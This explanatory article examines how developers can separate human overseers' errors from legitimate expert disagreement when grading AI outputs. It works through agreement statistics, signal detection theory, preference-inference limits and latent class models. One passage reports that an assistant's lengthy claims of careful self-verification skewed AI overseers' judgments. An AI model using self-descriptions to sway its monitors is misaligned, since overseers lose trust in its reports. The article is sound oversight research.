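# Telling overseer error from legitimate expert disagreement in AI oversight

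## What counts as an error and what counts as a disagreement

Developers of AI systems depend on human experts to tell them which outputs are good. For example, physicians grade a chatbot's answers to health questions, and the developer uses the grades to train the next version or to judge whether the chatbot is safe to release. An overseer is a person whose judgment of an AI system's output is used to train, test or supervise that system. Expert feedback is the labels, ratings and comparisons that overseers with professional knowledge provide.

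Experts often judge the same output differently. This is called discordance, whatever the cause. Some discordance comes from mistakes, and some from differences that each expert could defend to colleagues. Medical researchers have studied the problem for decades, because physicians also disagree about X-rays, biopsies and diagnoses.

An overseer makes an error when their judgment is wrong given the available facts or evidence, or when they would withdraw it after seeing what they had missed. A disagreement is legitimate when competent experts reach different judgments from the same evidence and can still defend them after review. Some conflicting judgments fit neither definition, as a hypothetical case shows.

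A man writes to a chatbot that he has felt tightness in his chest twice since yesterday. The chatbot names muscle strain, acid reflux and heart disease as possible causes and advises him to see a doctor within two days. In its last line it tells him to call an ambulance if the tightness returns. Two physicians grade the reply. The first marks it safe and the second marks it unsafe, and any of the following could explain the split:

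- The second physician skimmed the reply and missed the last line. She would change her grade on seeing it, so the grade is an error.
- She read every word, but on another morning she would have passed the same reply. Variation in one person's judgments of the same case at different times is occasion noise. It is not legitimate disagreement, since she has no settled view to defend, and it is an error only if a second look would lead her to withdraw the grade.
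- The man gave neither his age nor his medical history. One physician pictured a healthy student and the other a smoker of sixty, and each grade suits the patient its author had in mind. Neither physician is wrong, and they are not really judging the same case. The remedy is to supply the missing facts.
- Both physicians think heart disease unlikely, and equally so. The second still wants the man in an emergency department today, because she fears a missed heart attack far more than a wasted visit. The two have different thresholds: a threshold is how strong the evidence must be before a judge says yes, and it depends on how the judge weighs the two kinds of mistake. This is legitimate disagreement, unless the grading instructions had already fixed the threshold and one of them ignored it.
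- They hold different views of good care. One thinks a chatbot should give a firm instruction, and the other thinks it should lay out the options and leave the choice to the patient. This too is legitimate.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the HealthBench team offered a similar list for its own graders, physicians who grade AI replies in health conversations. The list includes ambiguous criteria and conversations, as well as differences in specialization, risk tolerance and communication style.

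### Where the definitions come from

Radiologists have long needed to distinguish error from legitimate disagreement, partly because of malpractice suits. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, writes that "error" implies that the correct answer is beyond dispute and that the radiologist should have reached it. Brady prefers "discrepancy" for a reasonable difference between conscientious practitioners. A second review, *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples*, uses a stricter test, under which an error has no acceptable cause and no scientific data in its defense, and all experts in the field would recognize it as an error. Few disputed grades would meet that standard, since a single expert's dissent would rule out calling a grade an error.

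Many radiologists use a looser rule, which counts any reading that departs substantially from the consensus of one's peers as an error. Brady describes the rule as common and reasonable but open to debate in individual cases. Its weakness for AI oversight is that it counts every minority opinion as a mistake, even one that later proves correct.

Brady also separates perceptual errors, in which the radiologist never notices a visible abnormality, from cognitive errors, in which the radiologist notices it but misreads its significance. Perceptual errors make up 60 to 80 percent of the total. The physician who skipped the chatbot's last line made a perceptual error, which is easier to settle because someone can point to the line.

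In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to turn the idea of a withdrawn judgment into a procedure. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they reviewed all the explanations, including their own, without names attached. A label counted as an error if the annotator who gave it no longer accepted any of the explanations for it. Annotators upheld 1,712 of their own 1,933 explanations. Removing the rest raised agreement between annotators from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Considerable variation remained, with an average of 1.5 accepted labels per pair.

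One pair of sentences shows a weakness in the procedure. The first said that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the second that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled this a contradiction and later withdrew the label, although two of the other three found the explanation for it sound. Experts may drop a defensible judgment out of diffidence after reading other people's reasons, or defend a mistake out of stubbornness. The definition of overseer error therefore also covers judgments that are factually wrong, even if the expert stands by them, and the definition of legitimate disagreement requires the expert to be competent as well as convinced.

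### How expert feedback enters an AI system

In the simplest arrangement, experts rate outputs on a scale, or mark them pass or fail, and the developer reports the average as the system's score. Experts may instead compare two outputs and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which outputs people would prefer and gives each one a score. The system being trained then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the system toward high-scoring answers. Direct preference optimization, a later method, skips the reward model and trains the system directly on the comparisons. Developers also use human labels to train classifiers that separate safe from unsafe content.

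Grading long written answers takes more structure, because there is no single correct answer to compare them with. Experts therefore write a rubric, a list of criteria for grading an output. But clinicians cannot grade as fast as models write. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites one vendor whose software drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week. Teams now give the rubric to an AI judge, a model that uses it to grade another system's output. They can calibrate the judge on a modest set of clinician grades, then use it to assess thousands of cases.

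An automated judge calibrated on clinicians' grades can repeat any errors in those grades across every output it scores. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an AI scribe, a program that writes up consultations, whose note omits the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the rubric has no item on follow-up advice, the judge may pass the note. If the team then keeps whichever version of the scribe scores highest, the omission may become more common. The same could happen if clinicians overlooked the omission while calibrating the judge.

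Errors need correcting before anyone trains on them. Legitimate disagreement needs different treatment, because rereading the chatbot's reply will never reveal which physician has the right threshold for calling an ambulance. A developer can record both grades and report how the system does under each. Or the developer can choose one standard, write it into the rubric ("any reply about recurrent chest tightness must advise same-day care"), and say who chose it and why. The usual practice of averaging does neither. If one expert gives an answer 1 out of 5 and another gives it 5, the average is 3, a mediocre grade that neither expert gave. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) call such averages "arithmetic compromises" in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, where they found three psychiatrists working from coherent but incompatible views of good care.

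### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of cases on which two judges give the same answer. It is easy to understand and can flatter the judges, since two people who pass nearly everything will agree nearly always, whether or not they look at the cases. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

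A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example in which two veterinary eye specialists independently examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit for breeding.

| | Examiner 2: fit | Examiner 2: unfit | Total |
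|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner 1: fit | 52 | 6 | 58 |
| Examiner 1: unfit | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 53 | 7 | 60 |

The examiners agreed on 52 + 1 = 53 dogs, or 88 percent. If each had given verdicts at random, but at their own usual rate, both would have said "fit" in 58/60 × 53/60 of cases, about 85.4 percent, and both "unfit" in 2/60 × 7/60, about 0.4 percent. Chance agreement is therefore 85.8 percent, which leaves little room for the examiners to do better. Kappa is (0.883 − 0.858) / (1 − 0.858), or 0.18, which is "slight" on one common scale.

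Kowalska and colleagues then kept the seven disagreements but changed the mix of the other dogs. With 27 dogs that both examiners called fit and 26 that both called unfit, observed agreement is still 88 percent, but chance agreement falls to about 50 percent and kappa rises to 0.77. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. It arises whenever one answer is much more common than the other, which will be the case when most of an AI system's answers are acceptable.

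Critics conclude that kappa is unfair to good judges. They object that experts get no credit for correctly recognizing that most cases are positive, and that kappa unrealistically assumes experts guess at random. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* sets out both complaints. But the low kappa for the dogs was also a warning, because the examiners called only eight dogs "unfit" between them and agreed on just one of those. Abou Mrad and colleagues construct an example in which the warning matters more. Clinicians find 5 unsafe notes among 100, and two AI judges each agree with the clinicians on 95 notes. One judge passes all five unsafe notes, while the other catches all five but also flags five safe ones. Percent agreement is the same for both judges, but kappa is 0 for the first and about 0.64 for the second. It makes sense to report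 the whole two-by-two table, along with agreement on each answer separately, which for the dogs was 94 percent on "fit" and 22 percent on "unfit".

For ratings on a scale, researchers usually report the intraclass correlation. It is the share of all the variation in the scores that comes from real differences between cases:

ICC = variance between cases / (variance between cases + variance between raters + residual variance)

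Suppose the variance between cases is 4 and the other two variances are 0.5 and 1.5. The correlation is then 4/6, or 0.67. If the same raters are given a more uniform batch, with a variance between cases of 1, the correlation drops to 1/3 even though the raters are just as careful. Like kappa, the correlation depends on both the raters and the cases, so comparing two studies can be misleading if one used more varied cases.

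Another version of the formula, the consistency form, leaves out the variance between raters. In the first batch it gives 4/5.5, or 0.73. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, show that a consistency figure above the ordinary one is a sign of systematic bias, as when one rater is steadily harsher than another. Such a gap suggests that the raters' thresholds differ, but it doesn't show whether the harsher rater is mistaken or merely cautious. All these statistics measure how much raters disagree but not why, and they count it as a success when two experts make the same mistake.

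### Noise to reduce, or information to keep

Two schools of thought give opposite advice about discordance. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, define noise as "variability in judgments that should be identical". Their standard example is medical. If two doctors give a patient two different diagnoses, Olivier Sibony argues in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, at least one of them must be wrong. The argument has simple mathematics behind it, which Daniel Kahneman explained to Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*:

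mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the scatter around that average. Measured by mean squared error, a group of experts who are right on average but scatter by ten points has as much error as a group who are all ten points too high. An organization can measure noise without knowing the right answers by giving the same case to many employees and comparing their judgments. When an insurance company tried this, its executives expected underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, but they differed by about 55 percent. To reduce noise, Kahneman and colleagues recommend methods that include breaking a judgment into parts, collecting opinions independently before averaging them, and replacing absolute scales with comparisons.

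The opposing school holds that developers discard information when they force experts into one answer. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, asked people to label the relation between medical terms in a sentence. One sentence said that patients with severe kidney failure who received gadolinium contrast dyes showed signs of fibrosis. Some annotators labeled the fibrosis a side effect, and others labeled the dye its cause. Both readings are reasonable, and Aroyo and Welty conclude that disagreement is "not noise but signal" because it marks vague sentences and overlapping categories. They add that more detailed guidelines raise agreement but don't improve quality, because annotators end up making choices they don't believe in.

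Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the views cannot all be right. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, named the position perspectivism and extended it to medicine. Researchers who follow its weak form collect many opinions but reduce them to one label, while those who follow its strong form keep every label through training and testing. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from 2020 to 2025 and found that treating disagreement as technical noise is still built into how the field collects labels.

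Each school's view fits its own examples. A patient either has a tumor or does not, so two contrary diagnoses cannot both be true. When people judge whether a reply is tactful enough, however, there is no true value from which the error equation could measure bias. Kahneman partly concedes this by limiting noise to unwanted variability, since nobody wants film reviewers, or team members with different expertise, to be identical. But his definition gives no way to decide which variability is unwanted. Prospect's *Signal failure*, a critical review of the book, raises this problem when it asks what exactly the signal is.

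Perspectivists have the reverse difficulty, since they can mistake error for legitimate disagreement. Basile and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides as a sign that medicine is less objective than people suppose. But graders who are poor at separating cases that truly differ would produce the same figure, and a lopsided mix of slides might too. Some variation is also not worth keeping. In 188 of their 500 sentence pairs, Weber-Genzel and colleagues found labels that the annotators themselves later rejected. Aroyo and Welty accept this in practice, since they mark workers who constantly disagree with everyone else as low quality. Plank lists separating error from signal among the field's open challenges.

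Abou Mrad and colleagues decide whether a difference is an error or a disagreement for each criterion, rather than for a whole dataset. A clinical note either kept the emergency instruction or it did not, so when clinicians differ on that criterion, someone has made an error and a review should settle it. Clinicians can have good reasons to differ on whether the note is complete enough, so their original judgments on that criterion should stand. An AI judge has to match the settled answer on the first kind of criterion. On the second kind, it has to fall within the range of the clinicians' judgments, and its developers should report where in that range it falls.

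## Why labels alone cannot fully separate error from a different standard

Abou Mrad and colleagues could sort their criteria because anyone can check a clinical note for the emergency instruction. Often, though, a developer has only the labels, which show whether each overseer flagged or passed an output. A careless overseer and a cautious one can produce very similar labels. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, helps explain why. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task.

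### A signal and a threshold

Suppose an overseer must judge whether each output is safe. She has only an impression of how dangerous it looks, which the model represents as a number, x. Unsafe outputs tend to have higher values of x than safe ones, but the two groups overlap because some safe outputs look alarming and some unsafe ones look fine. She flags an output whenever x exceeds her threshold.

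*Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024) sets out the standard version, in which x follows a bell curve for each group and both curves have the same spread. The sensitivity index d′ ("d-prime") measures the overseer's skill as the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations. At 0 the curves coincide and she is guessing, while at 3 they barely overlap. The criterion c is the position of her cutoff relative to the midpoint between the peaks. It is positive when she wants stronger evidence before flagging and negative when she flags readily.

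Anyone who knows which outputs are really unsafe can calculate both numbers from two rates. The hit rate H is the share of unsafe outputs she flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of safe outputs she flags:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. It gives an infinite value for a rate of exactly 0 or 1, which is common when a batch contains few unsafe outputs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the formulas to people checking AI-assisted work, avoids this by adding one half to each count.

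Take 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are unsafe. Overseer A flags 300 and overseer B flags 150.

| | Unsafe outputs flagged (of 200) | Safe outputs flagged (of 800) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer A | 147 | 153 | 1.50 | 0.12 |
| Overseer B | 98 | 52 | 1.49 | 0.77 |

A and B are equally skilled. A catches 50% more unsafe outputs than B but also raises about three times as many false alarms.

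As an overseer moves her cutoff from one extreme to the other, her hit rate and false-alarm rate rise or fall together. Plotting one against the other gives her receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the corner where she flags nothing to the corner where she flags everything, and is a straight diagonal if she is guessing. A and B are at different points on nearly the same curve. A more skilled overseer would have a higher curve, with more hits for any given rate of false alarms. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, compare the curve to an economist's production frontier: a judge's skill determines her curve, and her preferences determine her point on it. Two judges' curves can also cross, in which case neither judge is more skilled at every false-alarm rate.

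The best place to stop depends on how common unsafe outputs are and on how bad each kind of mistake is:

c* = [ln(share safe / share unsafe) + ln(cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d′

The harm of a miss or a false alarm is measured relative to judging the same kind of output correctly. An overseer should require more evidence before flagging an output as unsafe when unsafe outputs are rare, and less when missing one would be very harmful. Based on the table, A's cutoff is best for someone who considers a miss about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm, and B's is best for someone who considers it about 1.3 times as bad.

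Suppose both overseers think an output is 30 percent likely to be unsafe. Given their values, A should flag anything above 23 percent and B only anything above 44 percent, so A flags the output and B does not. They disagree even though they read the evidence identically and each acted correctly on her own values. If the output proves safe, A has raised a false alarm but has not made an overseer error, because the evidence she had justified the flag. Maniscalco and colleagues stress that a cutoff is optimal only for some stated goal.

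### What a flag rate leaves open

Overseers with the same values can still have different flag rates, because the formula for the best cutoff includes d′, which measures skill. Suppose two overseers agree that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and 200 of 1,000 outputs are unsafe. An overseer with a d′ of 1.5 should flag about 540 outputs, while one with a d′ of 0.75 should flag about 830. The less skilled overseer does better to flag most outputs because she often cannot tell which are dangerous. If both overseers consider the two mistakes equally bad, the more skilled one should flag about 125 and the less skilled one about 25. Chan and colleagues argue that imposing one rate on everybody can therefore do harm, since it stops less skilled judges from compensating for their lower skill.

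Thresholds can also move for no good reason. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check an assistant's restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation either met all of the user's criteria or broke one, and the customer review that exposed the fault was always visible. The researchers varied the assistant's account of how it had checked its own work, from no account to a long one that claimed careful verification. Across the five models, overseers caught at least 99 percent of the bad recommendations with or without an account. But as the account grew longer, the share of good recommendations that the most susceptible model wrongly rejected rose from 58 to 96 percent.

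Chen and colleagues describe this as a shift in threshold. At the extreme it also looks like a loss of skill, since a judge that rejects nearly every good recommendation is hardly telling good from bad. Either way, the presentation didn't change how harmful it is to accept a bad recommendation or reject a good one, so a developer who mistook the extra rejections for principled caution would be preserving a side effect of the presentation.

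All these calculations require the truth about each output, which the labels do not contain. Without it, A's 300 flags could reflect high skill with one cutoff or low skill with another. Latent class models can estimate accuracy from the pattern of agreement among several judges, but only with further assumptions.

### Nested and crossed flags

When two overseers label the same outputs, a developer can learn more from which outputs both flagged than from how many each flagged. Suppose A flags 300 outputs and B flags 150. If they would rank the outputs identically from most to least suspicious and differ only in their cutoffs, B's flags are the top 150 in that ranking and A's are the top 300. A has then flagged everything B has, and a difference in threshold is enough to explain their disagreement.

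Suppose instead that B flags 60 outputs that A passes:

| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| A passes | 60 | 640 | 700 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

A must think the 60 that only B flagged are less suspicious than the 210 that only A flagged, and B must think the opposite. So no pair of cutoffs on a shared ranking could produce this table.

Economists call the nesting condition monotonicity and need it for leniency designs, which *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) explains. Researchers measure the effect of a decision by comparing people who happened to be assigned a lenient decision-maker, such as a bail judge or patent examiner, with people assigned a strict one. The strict form of the condition is that a lenient judge grants everything a stricter one would grant. Chan and colleagues cite Vytlacil's proof that this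 is equivalent to judges sharing a single ranking of cases but using different cutoffs. Courts seldom give one case to two bail judges, so researchers usually have to test the condition indirectly. An AI developer can test it directly by giving two overseers the same 1,000 outputs and counting how many the stricter one approves but the more lenient one rejects.

B may still be making errors even if A flags everything she flags. If she reads only the first half of each reply, she may find every fault there that A finds and miss any in the second half. Her flags would then be a subset of A's, just as they would be if she were merely more tolerant.

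Crossed flags do not prove error either, partly because they can arise by chance. Two equally skilled overseers form their impressions separately, so an output may alarm one and not the other. If A and B have the skill and cutoffs in the first table, and their impressions of outputs of the same kind, safe or unsafe, vary independently, B should flag about 68 outputs that A passes. So although the 60 crossed flags rule out a pure difference in threshold, they don't indicate that either overseer is less skilled than the other.

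Two overseers can each flag a reply that the other passes, even without chance variation, because they may weigh criteria differently. Suppose A and B both score replies from 0 to 10 for danger and for overconfidence. One reply suggests a risky dose but is candid about the uncertainty, and both overseers give it 6 for danger and 1 for overconfidence. Another gives harmless advice with unwarranted certainty, and both give it 1 for danger and 6 for overconfidence. A puts three quarters of the weight on danger and one quarter on overconfidence, so her totals are 4.75 and 2.25. B reverses the weights, so her totals are 2.25 and 4.75. If each flags anything above 4, A flags only the risky dose and B flags only the overconfident reply. They reach opposite verdicts on both replies despite agreeing on every score, and this is legitimate disagreement unless the rubric had fixed the weights.

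*A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) uses a weaker condition, in which decisions must still nest among judges who share certain observed characteristics but may cross between judges of different types. A developer could apply the same idea to medical specialties. If cardiologists' flags nest with one another's, and so do family doctors', but the two groups' flags cross, individual carelessness is an unlikely cause. Different priorities would explain the pattern, but so would a blind spot shared by a whole specialty.

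### Many goals fit the same behavior

Collecting more labels would not remove the ambiguity. Overseer A might know that 20 percent of outputs are unsafe and think a miss is 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Or she might share B's values exactly but wrongly believe that 40 percent of outputs are unsafe. The first is a defensible view and the second is a factual mistake, but both lead to the same cutoff, so she would flag the same outputs either way. Even a developer who knew which outputs were unsafe could not tell from her labels which explanation was correct.

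Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general result, which appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2018. Their subject was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes what people do and infers what they want. They describe a person with three mathematical objects:

- The policy, π, is what the person does in every possible situation.
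- The reward function, R, is how much the person values each action in each situation.
- The planner, p, turns the reward function into behavior. It includes all of the person's reasoning ability and all of their biases.

A planner p turns a reward function R into a policy π, so p(R) = π. The observer knows π completely, which is far more than any set of labels could provide, and has to work out p and R. The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is to choose the planner that always produces π, whatever the reward function is. Perfect knowledge of someone's behavior therefore doesn't rule out any goals.

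The obvious response is to prefer simple explanations, as scientists do when many theories fit their data. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here because some absurd explanations are also among the simplest. Applied to overseer B, their three "degenerate" explanations are:

- B wants nothing, and flags these particular outputs out of fixed habit. In symbols, the pair is (p_π, 0).
- B's only goal is to flag exactly the outputs that she does flag, and she is perfectly rational, so none of her labels is an error. This is (p_g, R_π), where p_g is a planner that always takes the most rewarding action available.
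- B wants to do the opposite of what she does and fails every time, so all her labels are errors. This is (−p_g, −R_π).

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. A program that already generates B's behavior needs only a few more lines to express any of the three accounts. A realistic account has to specify each of her biases and its exact size. For example, what people will pay for goods shifts with irrelevant numbers they have just seen, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Any realistic account also has a negated version, (−p, −R), of about the same complexity. Under the negated version of B's account, she wants unsafe outputs released but reliably fails to release them. Penalizing slow programs as well as long ones does not solve the problem, and neither does limiting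 the complexity of only the goals or only the planner.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that realistic accounts are more complex than the degenerate ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer only as a conjecture with qualitative support. Human behavior is complicated however one describes it, and real goals combined with real biases might be the shortest way to generate it. A similar argument would also threaten physics, where "the law is that whatever happened had to happen" fits all the data. But this objection does little about the negated twin, which is only a couple of minus signs longer than the original, so simplicity gives little basis for deciding whether a physician wants patients to live.

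### Assumptions, outside evidence and asking

People nevertheless interpret one another constantly and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behavior looks like, and that they could not have learned these assumptions from observation alone. *Figuring out what Alice wants* calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice" for this reason.

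Some of these assumptions are easy to accept. Hardly any physician who grades a medical chatbot wants patients harmed, which rules out the negated twin. Standards of care do not depend on the day of the week, so occasion noise does not reflect a physician's values. It is riskier to assume, as many methods for learning from human choices do, that people usually pick what they value most and otherwise make random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann object that people also err systematically, and that such methods mistake repeated errors for preferences. For example, an overseer who always skipped the last paragraph of an answer would appear not to care about its content.

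Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, writes that the theorem is relevant but doesn't justify radical skepticism. In his optimistic scenario, a few labeled examples of bias are enough for an algorithm to interpret other material, such as psychology papers, and generalize correctly. In his pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are so entangled that the algorithm goes wrong as soon as it moves beyond the labeled examples. For instance, a cardiologist may suspect heart disease more often than her colleagues because the patients she usually sees have misled her, or because she has learned to notice something real. Labeled examples of obvious slips would not help an algorithm decide which explanation is right.

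Evidence about how a person reached a decision can help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob is betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and be relying on his confidence. In this hand, opposite goals lead to the same move. Someone who could inspect Alice's reasoning would see whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided they correctly understood what each step represented.

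For an overseer, the equivalent evidence includes how long she spent on a reply, which parts she opened and what notes she made. Outcomes can also help, as when Chan and colleagues used patients' later diagnoses to separate radiologists' skill from their preferences. But outcomes would not show whether A fears misses more than B does or overestimates how common unsafe outputs are.

The developer could ask A what share of outputs she thinks is unsafe. If she says 40 percent, she has made a factual mistake, and she may well change her cutoff when she hears the true figure. If she says 20 percent, which is correct, her caution probably reflects her values. But *Normative assumptions* points out that people sometimes lie or mislead, and that their opinions about themselves are biased too. Her answer is also more behavior, so the theorem applies to it as well. Armstrong compares such answers to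 a dishonest politician's speech, which nobody should take as literal information. Believing A is therefore an assumption, though a modest one if she has no reason to mislead.

In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. Their preferences should be the same in both settings, while some biases will affect only one, so a mismatch points to bias. Martin expects this to reduce the number of labeled examples an algorithm needs, but not to zero. Weber-Genzel and colleagues gave their annotators a second look, which works in a similar way but will miss a mistake that affects both occasions, such as a misreading of the guidelines.

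The theorem still allows a developer with enough of A's labels to predict her grades and train an AI judge to grade exactly as she does. But training the judge to improve on A, by keeping her standards and dropping her mistakes, requires an assumption or some evidence from outside the labels. Two developers who choose different assumptions or evidence may correct the same dataset in opposite directions. Each should publish the original labels with the corrected ones and state the assumption behind the corrections.

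## Estimating accuracy without a gold standard

The formulas for an overseer's skill and threshold require someone to know which outputs are really unsafe, and often nobody does. One shortcut is to treat the most senior person's answers as correct. Walter and Irwig note that it is tempting to assume a senior clinician is always right, but that this biases the estimated error rates of everyone else. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) cites an early example in which researchers score a computer diagnostic program against a physician they assume is infallible, so the physician's mistakes count against the program.

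Latent class models use the pattern of judgments to estimate both the unknown true answers and each judge's accuracy, without needing an infallible judge. This doesn't contradict the theorem that behavior alone cannot reveal a person's goals, because the models add assumptions about how judges make mistakes. The quality of the estimates depends on how accurate those assumptions are.

### Counting knowns and unknowns

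Suppose two graders each flag or pass the same batch of outputs. Every output falls into one of four groups: both graders flagged it, only the first did, only the second did, or neither did. The four shares add up to 100 percent, so only three of them are independent. Three numbers are not enough to determine the five that the developer wants: the share of outputs that are unsafe, and a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each grader.

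Adding a third grader makes eight patterns of labels possible, which gives seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. In general, n graders give 2ⁿ − 1 independent numbers for 2n + 1 unknowns. Four graders therefore give 15 numbers for 9 unknowns, and the extra numbers can be used to test the model.

Hui and Walter found a way to estimate accuracy with only two judges. If both judge two populations in which the condition is not equally common, each population supplies three numbers, for a total of six. If each judge's error rates are the same in both populations, there are also six unknowns: two error rates for each judge and one prevalence for each population.

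They tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, using results from 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 people from a study at a Missouri sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7 percent of the first group and 71.7 percent of the second had tuberculosis, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4 percent of cases and the Tine test 3.1 percent. When other researchers gave both tests to 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture, the Mantoux test missed 3.0 percent and the Tine test 3.3 percent. The agreement is impressive, but it covers only missed cases, since all 362 patients had the disease.

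A developer could apply the method to replies from an older and a newer chatbot if one produces more unsafe replies than the other. But the graders would have to be equally accurate on both. If the newer chatbot's unsafe replies are subtler, graders will miss more of them and the estimates will be wrong.

The method can also produce estimates too imprecise to use. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, reviews an application to 411 American trials for burglary and auto theft in the 1950s, with verdicts from both the jury and the judge in each trial. Joseph Gastwirth and Michael Sinclair used the two crimes as the two populations. They estimated that juries acquitted 19 percent of guilty defendants and that judges would have acquitted 1 percent. Their estimate of how often judges would have convicted an innocent defendant was zero, with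 a standard error of 40 percentage points, so the data provided almost no information about that rate. Spencer also doubts that error rates are constant, because the evidence is stronger in some trials than in others.

### The Dawid-Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often clinicians err when they compile a patient's record and nobody knows the true entry. Their model is still the usual starting point for combining labels from several people. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, describe it in terms of two sets of unknowns:

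- The prevalence πₖ is the share of cases whose true answer is k.
- The error matrix θⱼ gives the probability that judge j answers l when the true answer is k. If the only answers are "flag" and "pass", the matrix contains just the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and what remains of each.

The probability of all the labels together is

Pr(labels) = ∏ᵢ Σₖ πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

where yᵢⱼ is judge j's label for case i. For each case, the formula considers every possible true answer and multiplies the probabilities that the judges would have given the labels they did. Multiplying them assumes conditional independence: among cases with the same true answer, one judge's mistake doesn't make another judge's mistake more likely.

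The best estimates are those that make the observed labels most probable. Dawid and Skene found them with the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which they call "slow but sure". The algorithm starts from a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote. It calculates each judge's error rates as though the guess were correct, then uses those rates to re-estimate how likely each possible answer is for each case. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

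Here is an invented example in which three graders, Ito, Lopez and Shah, label 1,000 replies. The last column gives the model's final estimates.

| Ito | Lopez | Shah | Replies | Estimated chance that the reply is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flag | flag | flag | 73 | 99% |
| flag | flag | pass | 91 | 79% |
| flag | pass | flag | 21 | 86% |
| flag | pass | pass | 75 | 24% |
| pass | flag | flag | 17 | 47% |
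| pass | flag | pass | 179 | 4% |
| pass | pass | flag | 29 | 7% |
| pass | pass | pass | 515 | 0.4% |

A majority flagged 202 replies, so the algorithm begins by treating those as unsafe and the other 798 as safe. Ito flagged 185 of the 202, for a hit rate of 92 percent, and 75 of the 798, for a false-alarm rate of 9 percent. Lopez has a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 22 percent, and Shah's rates are 55 and 4 percent.

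Lopez and Shah flagged 17 replies that Ito passed. With these rates, the probability that a reply is unsafe and gets this pattern of labels is 0.202 × 0.084 × 0.896 × 0.550, or 0.0084. The probability that it is safe and gets the same pattern is 0.798 × 0.906 × 0.224 × 0.036, or 0.0059. The chance that such a reply is unsafe is therefore 0.0084 / (0.0084 + 0.0059), or 59 percent. In the next round, each of the 17 replies counts as 59 percent unsafe and 41 percent safe, which changes everyone's error rates slightly. Once the estimates settle, an unsafe reply is about 3.6 times as likely as a safe one to get this pattern, but safe replies are an estimated four times as common, so the chance that each of the 17 is unsafe falls to 47 percent.

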